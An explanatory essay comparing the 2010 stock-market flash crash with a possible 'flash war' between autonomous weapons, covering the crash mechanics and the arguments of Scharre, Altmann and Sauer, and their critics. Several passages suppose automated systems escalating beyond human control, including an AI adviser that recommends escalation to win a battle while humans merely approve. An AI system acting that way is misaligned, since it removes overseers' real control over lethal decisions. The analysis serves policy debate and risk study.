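# The financial flash crash as an analogy for accidental war

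## The stock market crash of 6 May 2010, minute by minute

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices, already lower on the day, dropped by a further 5 or 6% within minutes and then recovered almost as fast. Traders and journalists called it the flash crash, and the name has since spread to any very fast, deep fall in market prices that mostly reverses within minutes or hours. Computer programs did much of the trading, reacting to one another's orders within fractions of a second, and the steepest part of the fall lasted about fifteen seconds. Students of war discuss the episode because armed forces are developing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Some worry that if two opposing forces relied on such weapons, they might stumble into a "flash war", a conflict that begins or escalates because automated systems react to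 one another faster than people can intervene. Such a war would be accidental, because neither side's leaders would have chosen it.

The main official account comes from the staff of the two federal agencies that supervise American markets, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) for futures and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for shares. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) came out within two weeks of the crash. The CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) followed on 30 September, and most later accounts start from it, if only to disagree. (The commissioners who head the two agencies took no position on their staff's analysis.)

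### A nervous market with fewer and fewer buyers

Investors were selling well before the crash began. Greece was struggling with its debts, the price of insurance against a Greek default was rising, and at about 1 p.m. New York time the euro began to fall sharply against the dollar and the yen. By 2:30 p.m. the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large American companies, was down about 2.5%. The VIX, an index that rises when traders expect bigger price swings, had risen 22.5% since the market opened.

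Meanwhile, something less visible was happening in the order books. Shares and futures trade on exchanges, which are now mostly computers that match buyers with sellers. For each thing it trades, an exchange keeps an order book, a list of the standing offers to buy and sell, with prices and quantities. Suppose the book for a share holds offers to buy 100 at $40.00, 200 at $39.95 and 500 at $39.80. Someone who wants to sell 100 shares immediately gets $40.00 for each. Someone who wants to sell 800 immediately uses up all the offers, and the last 500 shares go for $39.80. Unless new offers have come in by then, the buying side of the book is empty, and the next seller has to take whatever price turns up. A market is liquid when people can buy or sell a lot without moving the price much. A rough measure of liquidity is the depth of the book, which is the total quantity of the standing offers.

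The order book that mattered most on 6 May was the one for the E-mini, a futures contract that trades electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. A futures contract is an agreement today on a price for settlement at a later date. The E-mini's value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, so an investor can bet on the whole stock market, or insure against a fall in it, with a single trade. One contract is worth 50 times the index, which came to roughly $55,000 that afternoon. The other popular way to do this is SPY, an exchange-traded fund, which holds the 500 shares and whose own shares trade on the stock exchanges. Between 2:30 and 3:00 p.m., E-mini trading was worth nearly five times as much as SPY trading, according to CME Group, which runs the Chicago exchange.

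CFTC and SEC staff found that standing offers to buy E-minis fell 55%, from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m. Offers to buy SPY fell from about $275 million to $220 million over the same period.

### A program set to 9%

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its large holding of shares. If share prices kept falling, gains on the futures would offset the losses on the shares. The staff did not name the company, which was Waddell & Reed, an American fund manager. In a statement reported in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, the company compared its 75,000 contracts with the 5.7 million traded that day. Its contracts were about 1.3% of that total.

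To sell that much, a seller can ask a broker to find buyers privately, enter the orders by hand over a day, or use a program that feeds orders into the market bit by bit. According to the CFTC and SEC staff, the choice is about how much human judgment goes into the trade. Only two single-day sales of that size or larger had taken place in the E-mini in the previous twelve months, one of them by the same company. That time, the company combined manual trading with several programs that took account of price, time and volume, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

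On 6 May the seller used a single program, whose only target was to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price and with no minimum time to finish. The program sold all 75,000 contracts in about twenty minutes.

A volume target is reasonable in ordinary conditions, when a busy market has plenty of buyers and a seller who keeps to 9% of the trading should hardly be noticed. But volume counts every trade, including those by buyers who don't intend to keep what they bought. If two traders pass one contract back and forth ten times, volume rises by ten without anyone new agreeing to own it.

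CME Group published the number of E-minis that traded in each five-minute stretch, which makes it possible to work out roughly what the 9% rule meant as the afternoon went on:

| Five minutes from | Contracts traded | Average per minute | 9% of that average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:30 p.m. | 73,880 | 14,776 | 1,330 |
| 2:35 p.m. | 161,723 | 32,345 | 2,911 |
| 2:40 p.m. | 247,653 | 49,531 | 4,458 |
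| 2:45 p.m. | 276,094 | 55,219 | 4,970 |
| 2:50 p.m. | 205,188 | 41,038 | 3,693 |

The last two columns are calculated and only approximate, because the program worked from the previous minute and the table uses five-minute averages. They give sales of about 41,000 contracts by 2:45, while the staff counted about 35,000, so the estimate is somewhat high but the overall pattern is right. The permitted pace of selling nearly quadrupled in 15 minutes without anyone at the fund deciding to sell faster.

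### The buyers turn into sellers

Some of the buyers in these sales were investors who wanted to hold the contracts, but many were market makers and traders who behave much like them. A market maker offers both to buy and to sell, earns the difference between the two prices, and hopes to resell what it buys within moments. The fastest traders of this kind are high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade in fractions of a second and hold positions only briefly. The staff classed sixteen E-mini accounts as high-frequency traders, and those accounts did almost a third of the day's trading.

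Together these accounts rarely held a net position of more than three or four thousand contracts, long or short. They bought as the fund's orders arrived and built up a net holding of about 3,300, close to their usual ceiling. Between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m. they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts at the prices on offer, adding to the fund's own selling, while taking part in over 33% of all trading. As volume rose, the fund's program sold faster to match, and the price of the E-mini fell by about 3% in four minutes.

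This is a positive feedback loop, in which an effect strengthens its own cause. The program's sales led other traders to trade more, which raised the volume, and the higher volume made the program sell more. The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* (2010) calls this a "negative feedback loop", which is understandable given the outcome, but in engineering, negative feedback damps a change, as when a thermostat switches off the heating in a warm room.

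The fall spread from the futures market in Chicago to the stock market through arbitrage. The E-mini, SPY and the 500 shares themselves are three ways of owning nearly the same thing, so their prices should stay in line, and traders called arbitrageurs profit when they don't. If the E-mini is a little too cheap, an arbitrageur buys it, sells SPY or a basket of the shares at the same moment, and keeps the difference. Arbitrageurs use programs that look for such gaps all day. Every E-mini they bought that afternoon came with a matching sale in the stock market, which moved the selling pressure from futures into shares. Over the same four minutes, SPY also fell by about 3%.

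The futures and share markets were closely linked. According to slides that SEC and CFTC (2010) staff showed at a joint meeting on 24 May, at 2:40 p.m. the S&P 500 index was down 4.35% on the day, the tracking fund 4.45% and the E-mini 4.43%. Accident researchers would call this tight coupling, a link between parts of a system that passes a disturbance on so quickly that nobody has time to intervene. The fall spread from futures to shares through thousands of small, sensible, profitable trades, without anyone having to decide to spread it. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, described the effect in *Crash Cart* the day after the staff published. Once the shock had hit one market, wrote Chilton (2010), arbitrageurs "moved to other venues and within minutes there was widespread disruption".

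### Fifteen seconds, and then five

By 2:45 p.m. the E-mini market was short of buyers who wanted to hold the contracts. The staff defined fundamental traders as those who buy or sell to take a position and keep it for a while. Between 2:32 and 2:45 the sellers in this group, including the mutual fund, sold more than 80,000 contracts net, about fifteen times as many as in the same thirteen minutes on the previous three days. The buyers in the group bought only about 50,000.

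Some traders then rushed to avoid being left holding the missing 30,000 contracts. From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, high-frequency traders rapidly bought contracts and resold them to each other, which the staff called a "hot-potato" effect. Each resale counted as volume, so they traded over 27,000 contracts in those fifteen seconds, about 49% of the total, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings.

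Standing offers to buy had dropped to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. Over the same fifteen seconds the price fell another 1.7% to its low for the day, 1056, more than 5% below its level at 2:41. According to CME Group, the gap between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell had been a quarter of a point, the smallest step the exchange allows, for most of that hour. Then, in about half a second, several traders sold a combined 1,100 contracts, the price dropped 12.75 points, and the gap widened to 6.5 points, or 26 steps. At that price 1,100 contracts are worth about $58 million. A sale of that size would have gone unnoticed in the morning, but it was now about as large as all the remaining offers to buy.

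At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers halted the market under a CME rule called Stop Logic. Many investors leave stop-loss orders with an exchange, which are instructions to sell automatically if the price falls to a certain level. When many of these orders sit just below the market price, the first to trigger can push the price down to the second, which pushes it down to the third, and so on. Stop Logic halts trading when the waiting orders would carry the price beyond a preset range. For a few seconds people and programs may enter, change or withdraw orders, but the exchange matches none of them.

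During the five-second halt, the pressure to sell partly eased and more offers to buy arrived. Trading resumed at 2:45:33 with the best offer to buy at 1056.50 and the best offer to sell at 1056.75, the usual quarter of a point apart, and the E-mini then climbed more than 40 points. Two weeks later, Eric Noll, an executive of the stock exchange operator Nasdaq, told a Senate committee that the pause had in effect halted the whole market in these futures, because the CME handled nearly 100% of it (Noll, 2010).

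The mutual fund's program kept selling as instructed throughout. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and continued until about 2:51, so it sold more than half of its total while the price was rising quickly. People still argue over how much of the crash was due to the program and how much to the other traders. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues concluded in *The Flash Crash*, using records of individual trades, that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash.

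### Why the market makers left

The Dow reached its low of 9,872.57 at 2:47 p.m., well over a minute after the E-mini had begun to recover. It had lost 573 points in the previous five minutes and stood 9.16% below the previous day's close. The SEC noted that this was not enough to trigger the rule that halts trading in all shares at once. The S&P 500 was down 8.58% at its worst and the fund that tracks it 10.12%, though the two had matched to a tenth of a percentage point at 2:40. The Dow then regained 543 points in about a minute and a half.

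A second shortage of buyers began at about 2:45, this time in individual shares, and some of them were hit hardest while the futures and the big indices were already recovering.

As a safety measure, firms that make markets in shares program their systems to pause when prices move beyond a set limit or the incoming data look wrong, so that traders and risk managers can see what is going on. On 6 May, prices moved beyond the limits at many firms at nearly the same time. The firms later told regulators' staff what they had been trying to work out in those few minutes. Their first worry was that errors in the data had made the prices on their screens wrong. They also had to check how much they had already lost that day, whether they had reached their own risk limits, and whether their computers could handle the traffic. They knew that exchanges sometimes cancel trades at absurd prices, so a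 firm that had bought a falling share and sold something else against it might be left with only one of the two trades.

So many different prices were falling at once that some firms also feared a cataclysm had happened and not yet reached the news. Their trading strategies were not designed for such an event. None had happened, and their only evidence for one was the prices, which had fallen partly because other firms had stopped buying.

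Some market makers came back with much wider gaps between their buying and selling prices. Others offered to trade smaller amounts, and a significant number left the market. A few switched to trading by hand, but volume in many shares had risen nearly tenfold and a person could follow only a few of them. High-frequency firms in the stock market were net sellers during the fall, like most others, and some of them cut back or stopped once individual shares began to behave oddly. Technical trouble added to the uncertainty. Noll reported that NYSE Arca, an electronic exchange belonging to the New York Stock Exchange's owner, had begun to have data problems that interfered with its links to Nasdaq and other exchanges.

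Small investors' orders indirectly made the shortage worse. Normally, most of these orders never reach a public exchange, because wholesale firms that work for the brokers buy the shares themselves and keep them or sell them later. That afternoon, many wholesalers instead passed most or all of the orders to the exchanges, where market makers had recently withdrawn from the order books. Many were stop-loss orders that the falling prices had just triggered. These sales pushed prices down further, starting another feedback loop that no large seller had caused.

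### A cent and a hundred thousand dollars

The oddest prices of the day came from stub quotes, which are offers that a firm expects nobody to accept. The rules required market makers to display offers to buy and sell at all times, and a firm that did not want to trade could comply by posting stub quotes. The Trade, a trade magazine, gives the standard example of an order to buy a share at a penny or to sell it at $100,000.

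A stub quote is harmless as long as there are real offers ahead of it. But many people sell with a market order, an instruction to sell immediately at the best available price, with no minimum. This is safe on an ordinary day. When a market order to sell reached an order book with no real buyers left, the best available price was a one-cent stub quote, and the exchange's computer matched the two as it would any other pair. Likewise, if the only remaining offer to sell was at $100,000, a buyer using a market order paid that price.

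Shares in Accenture, a large consulting company, were among those that fell to their stub quotes, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC bans stub quotes blamed for flash-crash losses*. The SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, told the Senate about a share that opened above $40 and at one point traded for a penny. Other large companies had smaller falls, including two of the thirty in the Dow. Procter & Gamble fell by about 36% and 3M by about 18%, according to Schapiro (2010).

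Almost 8,000 shares and funds traded that day, and many of them fell 5, 10 or 15% before recovering most of the loss. At their lowest point, the paper loss came to some $862 billion. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. about 2 billion shares changed hands for more than $56 billion, over 98% of them at prices within 10% of their 2:40 value. But more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, many of them from the orders of small investors, were made at prices 60% or more away from those of 2:40. After the close, the exchanges agreed to cancel these trades.

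The recovery in shares had no single turning point like the five-second halt in the futures. People at the trading firms checked their data and systems, concluded that both were sound and that nothing terrible had happened, and began to quote prices again. By about 3:00 p.m. most shares were back at levels that buyers and sellers broadly agreed on. The Dow was then down 4.26% from the previous day's close, compared with 3.91% at 2:40, before the plunge. It kept recovering for the rest of the session and finished at 10,520.32, a loss of 3.20%.

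## The argument that automated weapons could start a war the same way

Within about a year of the crash, writers on military robots were citing it. One was Patrick Lin, who headed a group on ethics and new technology at California Polytechnic State University and mentioned the crash in an interview for Popular Science's *The Terminator Scenario*. Lin thought people could not ignore the risk of machines slipping out of human control, and he gave the software that runs much of modern business as an example. He said computers that process information faster than people can might "crash the stock market or potentially launch wars", but he did not explain how a computer would launch a war.

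Peter Asaro, a philosopher at the New School in New York, co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns against autonomous weapons. He told The Daily Beast (2013) that competing autonomous systems "can escalate quickly and unpredictably". Global News' *Stop killer war machines* reports that he cited the flash crash as a troubling sign in April 2014, when he was in Ottawa with campaigners who wanted Canada to lead an effort to ban such weapons. In a Live Science interview that appears in Stanford CIS's *How Real-Life AI Rivals 'Terminator'*, he also called the crash a precedent for what might happen when several autonomous weapons meet.

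The phrase "flash war" appeared a year later, and Alexander Velez-Green, then a research intern at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, may have coined it. Defense One published his essay, *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War*, in April 2015, during the week when governments met in Geneva to talk about autonomous weapons. He discussed the crash alongside a Soviet false alarm in 1983 and two bookselling programs that had driven the price of a textbook on flies above $23 million. He wrote that autonomous weapons reacting to one another could start a "flash war" instead of a flash crash.

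He says the mutual fund's program had instructions to sell as fast as possible, but it actually sped up as others traded more. This made the program part of the feedback loop, which suits his argument better than a program that gave the market one hard push.

A second essay that Defense One (2015) published the same month described the danger as one of rare failures. Even an autonomous weapon that performed perfectly 99.99% of the time would fail once in 10,000 times, and the essay cited the interaction of trading programs on 6 May as an example of how such failures arise.

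Paul Scharre did the most to make the comparison familiar. He is a former US Army Ranger who helped write the American military's guidelines on autonomous weapons and later joined CNAS. The fourth part of his book *Army of None* (2018) is titled "Flash War" and opens with the chapter "Bot vs. Bot: An Arms Race in Speed". The same year, he wrote in *A Million Mistakes a Second*, an article in Foreign Policy, "Flash crashes are bad enough; a flash war would be downright disastrous."

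The fullest academic version came from Jürgen Altmann, a physicist at the Technical University of Dortmund, and Frank Sauer, a political scientist at the Bundeswehr University in Munich. Altmann and Sauer (2016), in *Speed Kills*, a blog post, called for brakes on the development of these weapons. The longer case is in Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, an article in the journal Survival. None of these writers numbers the steps of the argument, but together they amount to this:

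1. Speed wins engagements, so each side hands decisions to machines for fear of being slower than its rival.
2. Each side keeps its programs secret, so nobody can test how the two sides' programs will interact.
3. A false signal can start a feedback loop between them.
4. People are too slow to break the loop.
5. No authority stands above both sides with the power to stop it.

If all five hold, two governments that both want peace could still end up at war.

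### Why cautious governments might hand over the decision

Scharre starts with air combat, where strategists speak of the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide and act). A pilot with a slightly worse aircraft can win by completing this loop faster than the opponent, and machines complete it faster than any pilot. Speed became a similar advantage for trading firms when microseconds came to be worth millions of dollars.

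When Scharre wrote, at least 30 countries were already defending ships, bases or vehicles with weapons that could fire on incoming rockets and missiles by themselves unless a human supervisor stopped them. The American navy's Aegis system is one. The countries had good reason to use these weapons, because a large enough salvo arrives too quickly for people to deal with each missile in turn.

Scharre expected the same pressure to affect attack weapons. Several countries, including China, Russia and the United States, were developing stealth drones to fly deep into enemy airspace, where jamming might cut them off from their operators. A government could limit such a drone to bombing fixed targets that people had approved beforehand. But many of the most valuable targets, such as missile launchers, are mobile, and a drone that has to wait for human approval may lose them.

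Altmann and Sauer quote remarks that Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, made at a public event in March 2016. Work said the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines except for things that happen faster than people can react, such as cyber and electronic warfare. But he added that America might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are", and would then have to decide how best to compete. He admitted that the Pentagon had not fully worked out the answer.

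Work's remark shows why the argument doesn't depend on a government being reckless. Suppose two countries would both prefer that people make every decision to fire. If one suspects that the other is about to delegate those decisions to machines, it has a reason to delegate too, and the other can reason the same way. Scharre similarly thinks armed forces are unlikely to field weapons they know they can't control, but he expects them to field weapons they haven't fully tested if the alternative is to fall behind.

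Altmann and Sauer, citing an earlier report by Scharre, acknowledge that commanders also have a selfish reason to keep people involved, because autonomous weapons might attack their own side too fast for anyone to intervene. Scharre adds that forces that react too fast for their own commander to follow may no longer be carrying out the commander's plan. How far commanders delegate therefore depends on whether these fears outweigh the pressure to delegate, and neither Scharre nor Altmann and Sauer offer a way to measure that.

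### Programs that have never met

An air force can test its drones against a model of the enemy's drones, but the model is partly guesswork because, as Scharre says, adversaries are unlikely to give easy access to their tactics and hardware. This is a particular problem for machine-learning systems, which derive their behaviour from examples and can fail when the real world differs from those examples. Altmann and Sauer say that the interactions of opposing swarms "could not be tested or trained for beforehand", and that nobody could foresee all the possible outcomes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF 2018), an American digital-rights group, similarly described the interactions between military AI systems as "impossible to model" and ranked them as the greatest risk of using AI in war.

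Even one machine on its own is hard to test. A US Air Force report quoted in Popular Science described autonomous systems as relatively easy to build but said it was hard to prove that they work. It identified the lack of certifiable trust as the biggest technical barrier to using them. Flight tests are expensive and cover few situations, while simulations cover many but may leave out whatever goes wrong in real use. More testing by one country doesn't solve the problem either, because a rival may try to catch up by testing less.

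The trading firms of 2010 also kept their programs secret from one another. But those programs traded against each other every working day, so a firm could watch how other firms' orders behaved and adjust. Two opposing swarms might meet for the first time during a crisis, so in this respect the comparison with the stock market probably understates the danger.

### Two swarms and a glint of sunlight

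Altmann and Sauer's main example begins with a severe political crisis in which both sides believe war could break out. Each side has sent out a swarm, a large group of drones that coordinate with one another, and the two swarms are close together. Such swarms were already being tested when Altmann and Sauer wrote. In October 2016 the US Department of Defense demonstrated 103 small drones, called Perdix, that made decisions collectively and could rearrange themselves in flight.

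At close range, the software that controls a swarm has only a fraction of a second to move the drones out of the way or strike back when it detects signs of an attack. If it waits until an attack is certain, the swarm may lose many drones before it fires, which is why Altmann and Sauer call this a "use-them-or-lose-them situation".

Suppose sunlight glints off something and the software on one side, A, classifies the glint as the flame of a rocket. A's drones fire. The sensors on the other side, B, correctly register an attack, and B's drones fire back. A's sensors now register real rocket flames. The software made one mistake, at the beginning, and after that both sides had accurate information about what the other was doing. Anyone at A's headquarters who looked at the data a few seconds later would find plenty of evidence that B was attacking.

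If A's drones swerved to avoid the imaginary rocket, B's software might treat the swerve as the start of an attack. Altmann and Sauer list sudden and unexpected moves by the adversary among the false signs that could set off escalation.

Some market makers were caught in a similar feedback loop on 6 May. They feared a disaster because of prices that other firms had helped to cause by withdrawing from the market.

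But a feedback loop grows only if its loop gain, the size of each round relative to the one before, is above 1. Suppose that 10 drones attack and each side replies with one and a half times as many drones as it just faced. The replies then involve 15 drones, then about 23, 34 and 51. If each side instead replies with half as many, the numbers are 5, then 2 or 3, then 1, and the fighting ends. Altmann and Sauer claim that the swarms could escalate, but they don't estimate how likely this is or how strongly each side's software would reply.

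They support the scenario with two kinds of evidence. The first is Cold War false alarms, when both American and Soviet warning systems reported nuclear attacks that weren't happening. Sunlight reflected off clouds caused one, and training tapes that someone had accidentally fed into the system caused another. The second is civilian cases in which interacting programs ran out of control, such as the textbook and the flash crash. They want to show that their fear rests on more than the theory of "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that are bound to happen eventually in complex, tightly coupled systems. But neither kind of evidence includes a case in which a false alarm led two opposing automated forces to attack each other.

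Altmann and Sauer fear that if automated weapons did start a war, the fighting might not stay conventional. Swarms could attack the vehicles that carry nuclear weapons, or the antennas and sensors that nuclear forces depend on. An attacker might have little confidence that it could disarm its enemy this way, but the possibility alone would make nuclear-armed states more nervous in a crisis.

### The same loop between computer networks

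Velez-Green thought that the danger was greatest in cyberspace, where attack and defence both have to be highly automated because everything happens so fast. In his example, Country A breaks into Country B's networks to steal information. B's defences automatically trace the intrusion and attack A's computers, a practice known as hacking back. A's defences do the same in return. (He noted that hacking back was not American policy and was not expected to become so, and that it would be very difficult to do, though possible.)

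His example also suggests why the loop gain might be above 1. A defensive system might have automatic red lines, and start retaliating against networks it had previously left alone once the volume of attacks passed a certain level. Each side's replies would then push the other over its next red line. The exchange could also spread without red lines, as attacks knocked out some networks and others came online to retaliate. The first move here is a hostile act, unlike the glint of sunlight, but it is a theft, and neither government intended a war.

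Velez-Green then supposed that B's operators notice early what is happening and want it to stop. If they switched off their counterattacks, A's would continue and B would be exposed. A's operators have the same problem. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Without trust, or somebody to enforce a deal, neither side can safely stop first, so even operators who are quick enough to intervene may decide not to.

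### Minutes in the Cold War, half a second now

Velez-Green, like Altmann and Sauer, uses Cold War examples of people stopping a machine's mistake. On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet warning system called Oko reported, with the highest confidence, that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was required to pass the alert to his superiors. He distrusted the new system and thought a real American attack would involve far more missiles, so he kept the alert to himself. It was a false alarm. Velez-Green calls a person in this position a "human circuit breaker", after the rules that automatically pause trading when prices move too far or too fast.

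Petrov had time to think. According to Altmann and Sauer, Cold War leaders had between 10 and 30 minutes before ballistic missiles arrived and several hours before bombers and cruise missiles did. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, they also had a hotline between Washington and Moscow. Popular Science reported that a soldier supervising C-RAM, a gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and shells, may have as little as half a second to decide to override it and do so.

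People with enough time don't always use it as Petrov did. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's automated radar system had misidentified the airliner as a fighter jet, and the crew trusted the system over data that contradicted it. Velez-Green mentions the case, and claims only that human involvement gives people a chance to keep a single tragedy from becoming a catastrophe.

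He also thought autonomous weapons had great potential to make relations between states more stable. His essay ends with questions for the armed forces developing them, such as whether other autonomous weapons, friendly or hostile, will be operating in the same place. Altmann and Sauer, by contrast, want a treaty banning autonomous weapons.

### Nobody above both sides

The five-second halt that ended the fall in futures on 6 May applied to every trader at once, so it left nobody at a disadvantage. Nobody could halt a battle this way, because no single organisation's computers handle every shot.

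Altmann and Sauer raise this difference themselves. They write that people, or rapid mechanisms that people program in advance, can act as a fail-safe where "an overarching authority exists to enforce a shared set of rules", as on a stock exchange but "unlike in international politics". They credit the pause to circuit breakers set up by the authorities that monitor the market, although the halt at 2:45 was the Chicago exchange's own rule. This error doesn't weaken their point, because the exchange had enough authority over its traders to stop trading.

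Altmann and Sauer would agree that wars lack the referees that markets have, but they would treat this as a reason for more concern rather than an objection to the analogy. If trading programs could do so much damage in a market with a referee, a similar loop between armed forces should be more dangerous, because there would be no referee to stop it as there was in 2010. Scharre similarly writes that regulators managed the risk with circuit breakers but "battlefields lack these fail-safes".

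Altmann and Sauer also say the loop needs two sides with similar weapons, so they don't expect it when a force with autonomous weapons fights one without them. They worry about rivals such as Russia and the members of NATO.

### A circuit breaker by treaty

If the problem is the lack of a referee, one response is to try to build a substitute, as Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton propose in *Preventing a flash war*. The article, from the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, followed a 2025 executive order on AI by President Trump. Brown commands an American infantry battalion, Gould is a mathematician who used to work in investment, and Hamilton is a former bond trader and soldier who teaches military ethics at Oxford.

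They draw a stronger conclusion from the crash than most writers do. They argue that if it could happen in a tightly regulated market, where the behaviour of programs ought to be relatively easy to predict, a flash war could break out even faster on a battlefield. They also think that human intervention made the crash worse, because investors sold parts of their holdings as prices fell. This account is incomplete, since people at the trading firms also brought about the recovery in individual shares.

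They conclude from this that having a person in the loop may not be enough. In one of their examples, an AI system warns commanders that Russian tanks are crossing the Suwalki Gap, the strip of land along the border between Poland and Lithuania, and suggests several ways to respond. The commanders have only a few minutes, too little time to verify the warning or consult their contingency plans, so they probably choose from the machine's list. A person has approved the decision, as American policy requires, but the machine has largely made it. A system designed to win the battle may also recommend escalating because that helps to win it, even if it starts a wider war.

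Brown and colleagues therefore want something that stops both sides at once. They accept that copying the stock market's circuit breakers wouldn't work, because the exchange operates those and a battlefield has no central operator. Instead, they suggest an "escalation metric", a measure of how fast a conflict is growing, which could include growth in the number of combatants, the opening of new fronts and the variety of weapons in use. A treaty would require every country to build a circuit breaker based on this metric into all its military AI systems. If the fighting escalated too rapidly, the breakers would pause or scale back offensive action on all sides, both by autonomous weapons and by the AI systems that advise commanders. Surveillance and reconnaissance would continue, so that commanders could see what was happening and decide what to do.

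They cite the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the ban on chemical weapons, as a precedent for this kind of cooperation between countries. They also want the Pentagon's office for digital technology and AI to test the circuit breakers in simulations of escalating conflicts before anyone relies on the idea.

Those who propose this circuit breaker also raise an objection, that it might favour aggressors who learn to stay below its threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that the breaker trips when the number of combatants doubles within an hour. An attacker who increases its forces by 40% every hour never trips it, but has nearly four times as many combatants after four hours. A surprised defender who rushes in reinforcements all at once might trip it immediately.

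Brown and colleagues reply first that the designers of the metric should allow for subtler forms of aggression, and that the rules could let defenders respond in proportion. But somebody would still have to define subtle aggression in terms that a computer can measure and rival governments accept, and attackers could learn from any published definition what to avoid. Their second reply is that even if the defenders lose some ground in the short term, the breaker keeps a skirmish from turning into a broader war. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much ground is at stake and how likely the broader war was, and a government whose territory is under attack may weigh those differently from its allies.

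Altmann and Sauer had already considered a related agreement among the major powers to limit or rule out encounters between autonomous weapons, especially swarms. They doubted that any state with such weapons would give up so much military capability. The treaty that Brown and colleagues describe would face the same reluctance, whether or not the circuit breaker would work in the middle of a battle.

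### From weapons to AI in general

Other writers have applied the comparison to all military decisions, including those that people still make. In August 2015 the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, an American think tank, published an article that used trading firms as a model for what it called "high-frequency" military AI. The institute worried that if the other side's systems decide in an instant, a leader who stops to think through the consequences becomes inefficient and perhaps a danger to the country. This comparison is with ordinary high-frequency trading, which is too fast for human traders to match even when nothing goes wrong.

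Three American officers, Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), extended the idea to nuclear war in PRISM, a journal of the US National Defense University. Their article opens with an invented history in which American and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange in the western Pacific on 17 May 2024. Nobody in the story, including the people who gave the orders, is sure what caused this "flash war", but its historians are confident that neither side had deployed fully autonomous weapons. The scenario has the speed and confusion of the flash crash but no machines that fire by themselves, which makes it similar to the example of the commanders in the Suwalki Gap.

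Scharre's warning has also reached people who worry about AI in general. In a recent podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he argues that war is heading towards a "battlefield singularity", the point at which combat moves too fast for people to follow. He had earlier credited the term to Chinese military academics. The interview also returns to Work's problem of the less scrupulous rival, citing another remark in which Work asked how America should respond if its competitors used "Terminators" that made bad decisions but made them faster. The introduction to the interview describes flash wars as conflicts that spiral out of control "as quickly and inexplicably as a flash crash".

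"Inexplicably" is stronger than what Scharre wrote about the 2010 crash. He wrote in Foreign Policy that its causes were still in dispute and that there had probably been several, including the automated selling program, the unusually nervous market, high-frequency trading and spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders. On that account, algorithms reacting to one another were one of several causes, some of which were human.

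## The argument that war is too unlike a market

Most of the arguments against the comparison come from writers who weren't responding to it. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay 2023) argues that AI's success in business is a poor guide to how it will perform in war. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on new military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, thinks armed forces fear accidents enough to be careful about what they automate, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz 2026) makes this argument about nuclear weapons. Only *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys 2018) discusses trading programs directly. Nathan Leys, then a law student at Yale, treats flash crashes as a warning, but he also describes crises in which a clash between machines gives governments a way to avoid fighting.

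Together they suggest that armed forces will find decisions harder to automate than trading firms did, will be less eager to try, and will still have to choose whether to go to war over a clash between machines.

### Why trading was easy to automate

Lindsay borrows from economics the idea that a decision needs data, a prediction, a judgment about what matters, and an action. Machine learning supplies the prediction, which here includes filling in missing information, such as what a blurred image shows. A weather program can give the chance of rain, but whether to take an umbrella depends on how much you mind getting wet. Easily available predictions are therefore most useful to people who have good data and know what they want. Lindsay thinks both depend on institutions, the shared rules and arrangements that let people work together.

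In the E-mini market, every contract was identical, the exchange reported prices in a standard format, and its rules defined what an order meant. Programs could learn from millions of earlier trades, and a firm could soon see whether it had made money. Trading programs did not have to work out whether a sell order was really a sell order, whereas the drones in Altmann and Sauer's example have to work out whether a flash of light is a rocket.

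In war, no government stands above the two sides, so each has good reason to hide and bluff. Wars are also rare, which leaves few examples to learn from, and people on the same side often disagree about what they are fighting for. Lindsay considers eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell think make a task suitable for machine learning, and finds nearly all of them hard to meet in war. Tolerance for error is a partial exception, because commanders expect some bombs to miss. Another condition is that the subject being learned shouldn't change quickly, so if AI speeds up war, as many people expect, it also makes war harder for AI to learn.

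Lindsay supports this with an episode from the 1980s. Under the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's government hoped to build an automated system that would shoot down enemy missiles. David Parnas, a computer scientist, resigned from a panel that advised the project because he thought nobody could write trustworthy software for it. The programmers would have to guess the characteristics of enemy missiles and decoys, the enemy could change them on the day of an attack, and nobody could test the system realistically before it was needed. Armed forces usually repair faulty software while using it. Parnas described programmers flying out to Navy ships by helicopter, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. A missile war of 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

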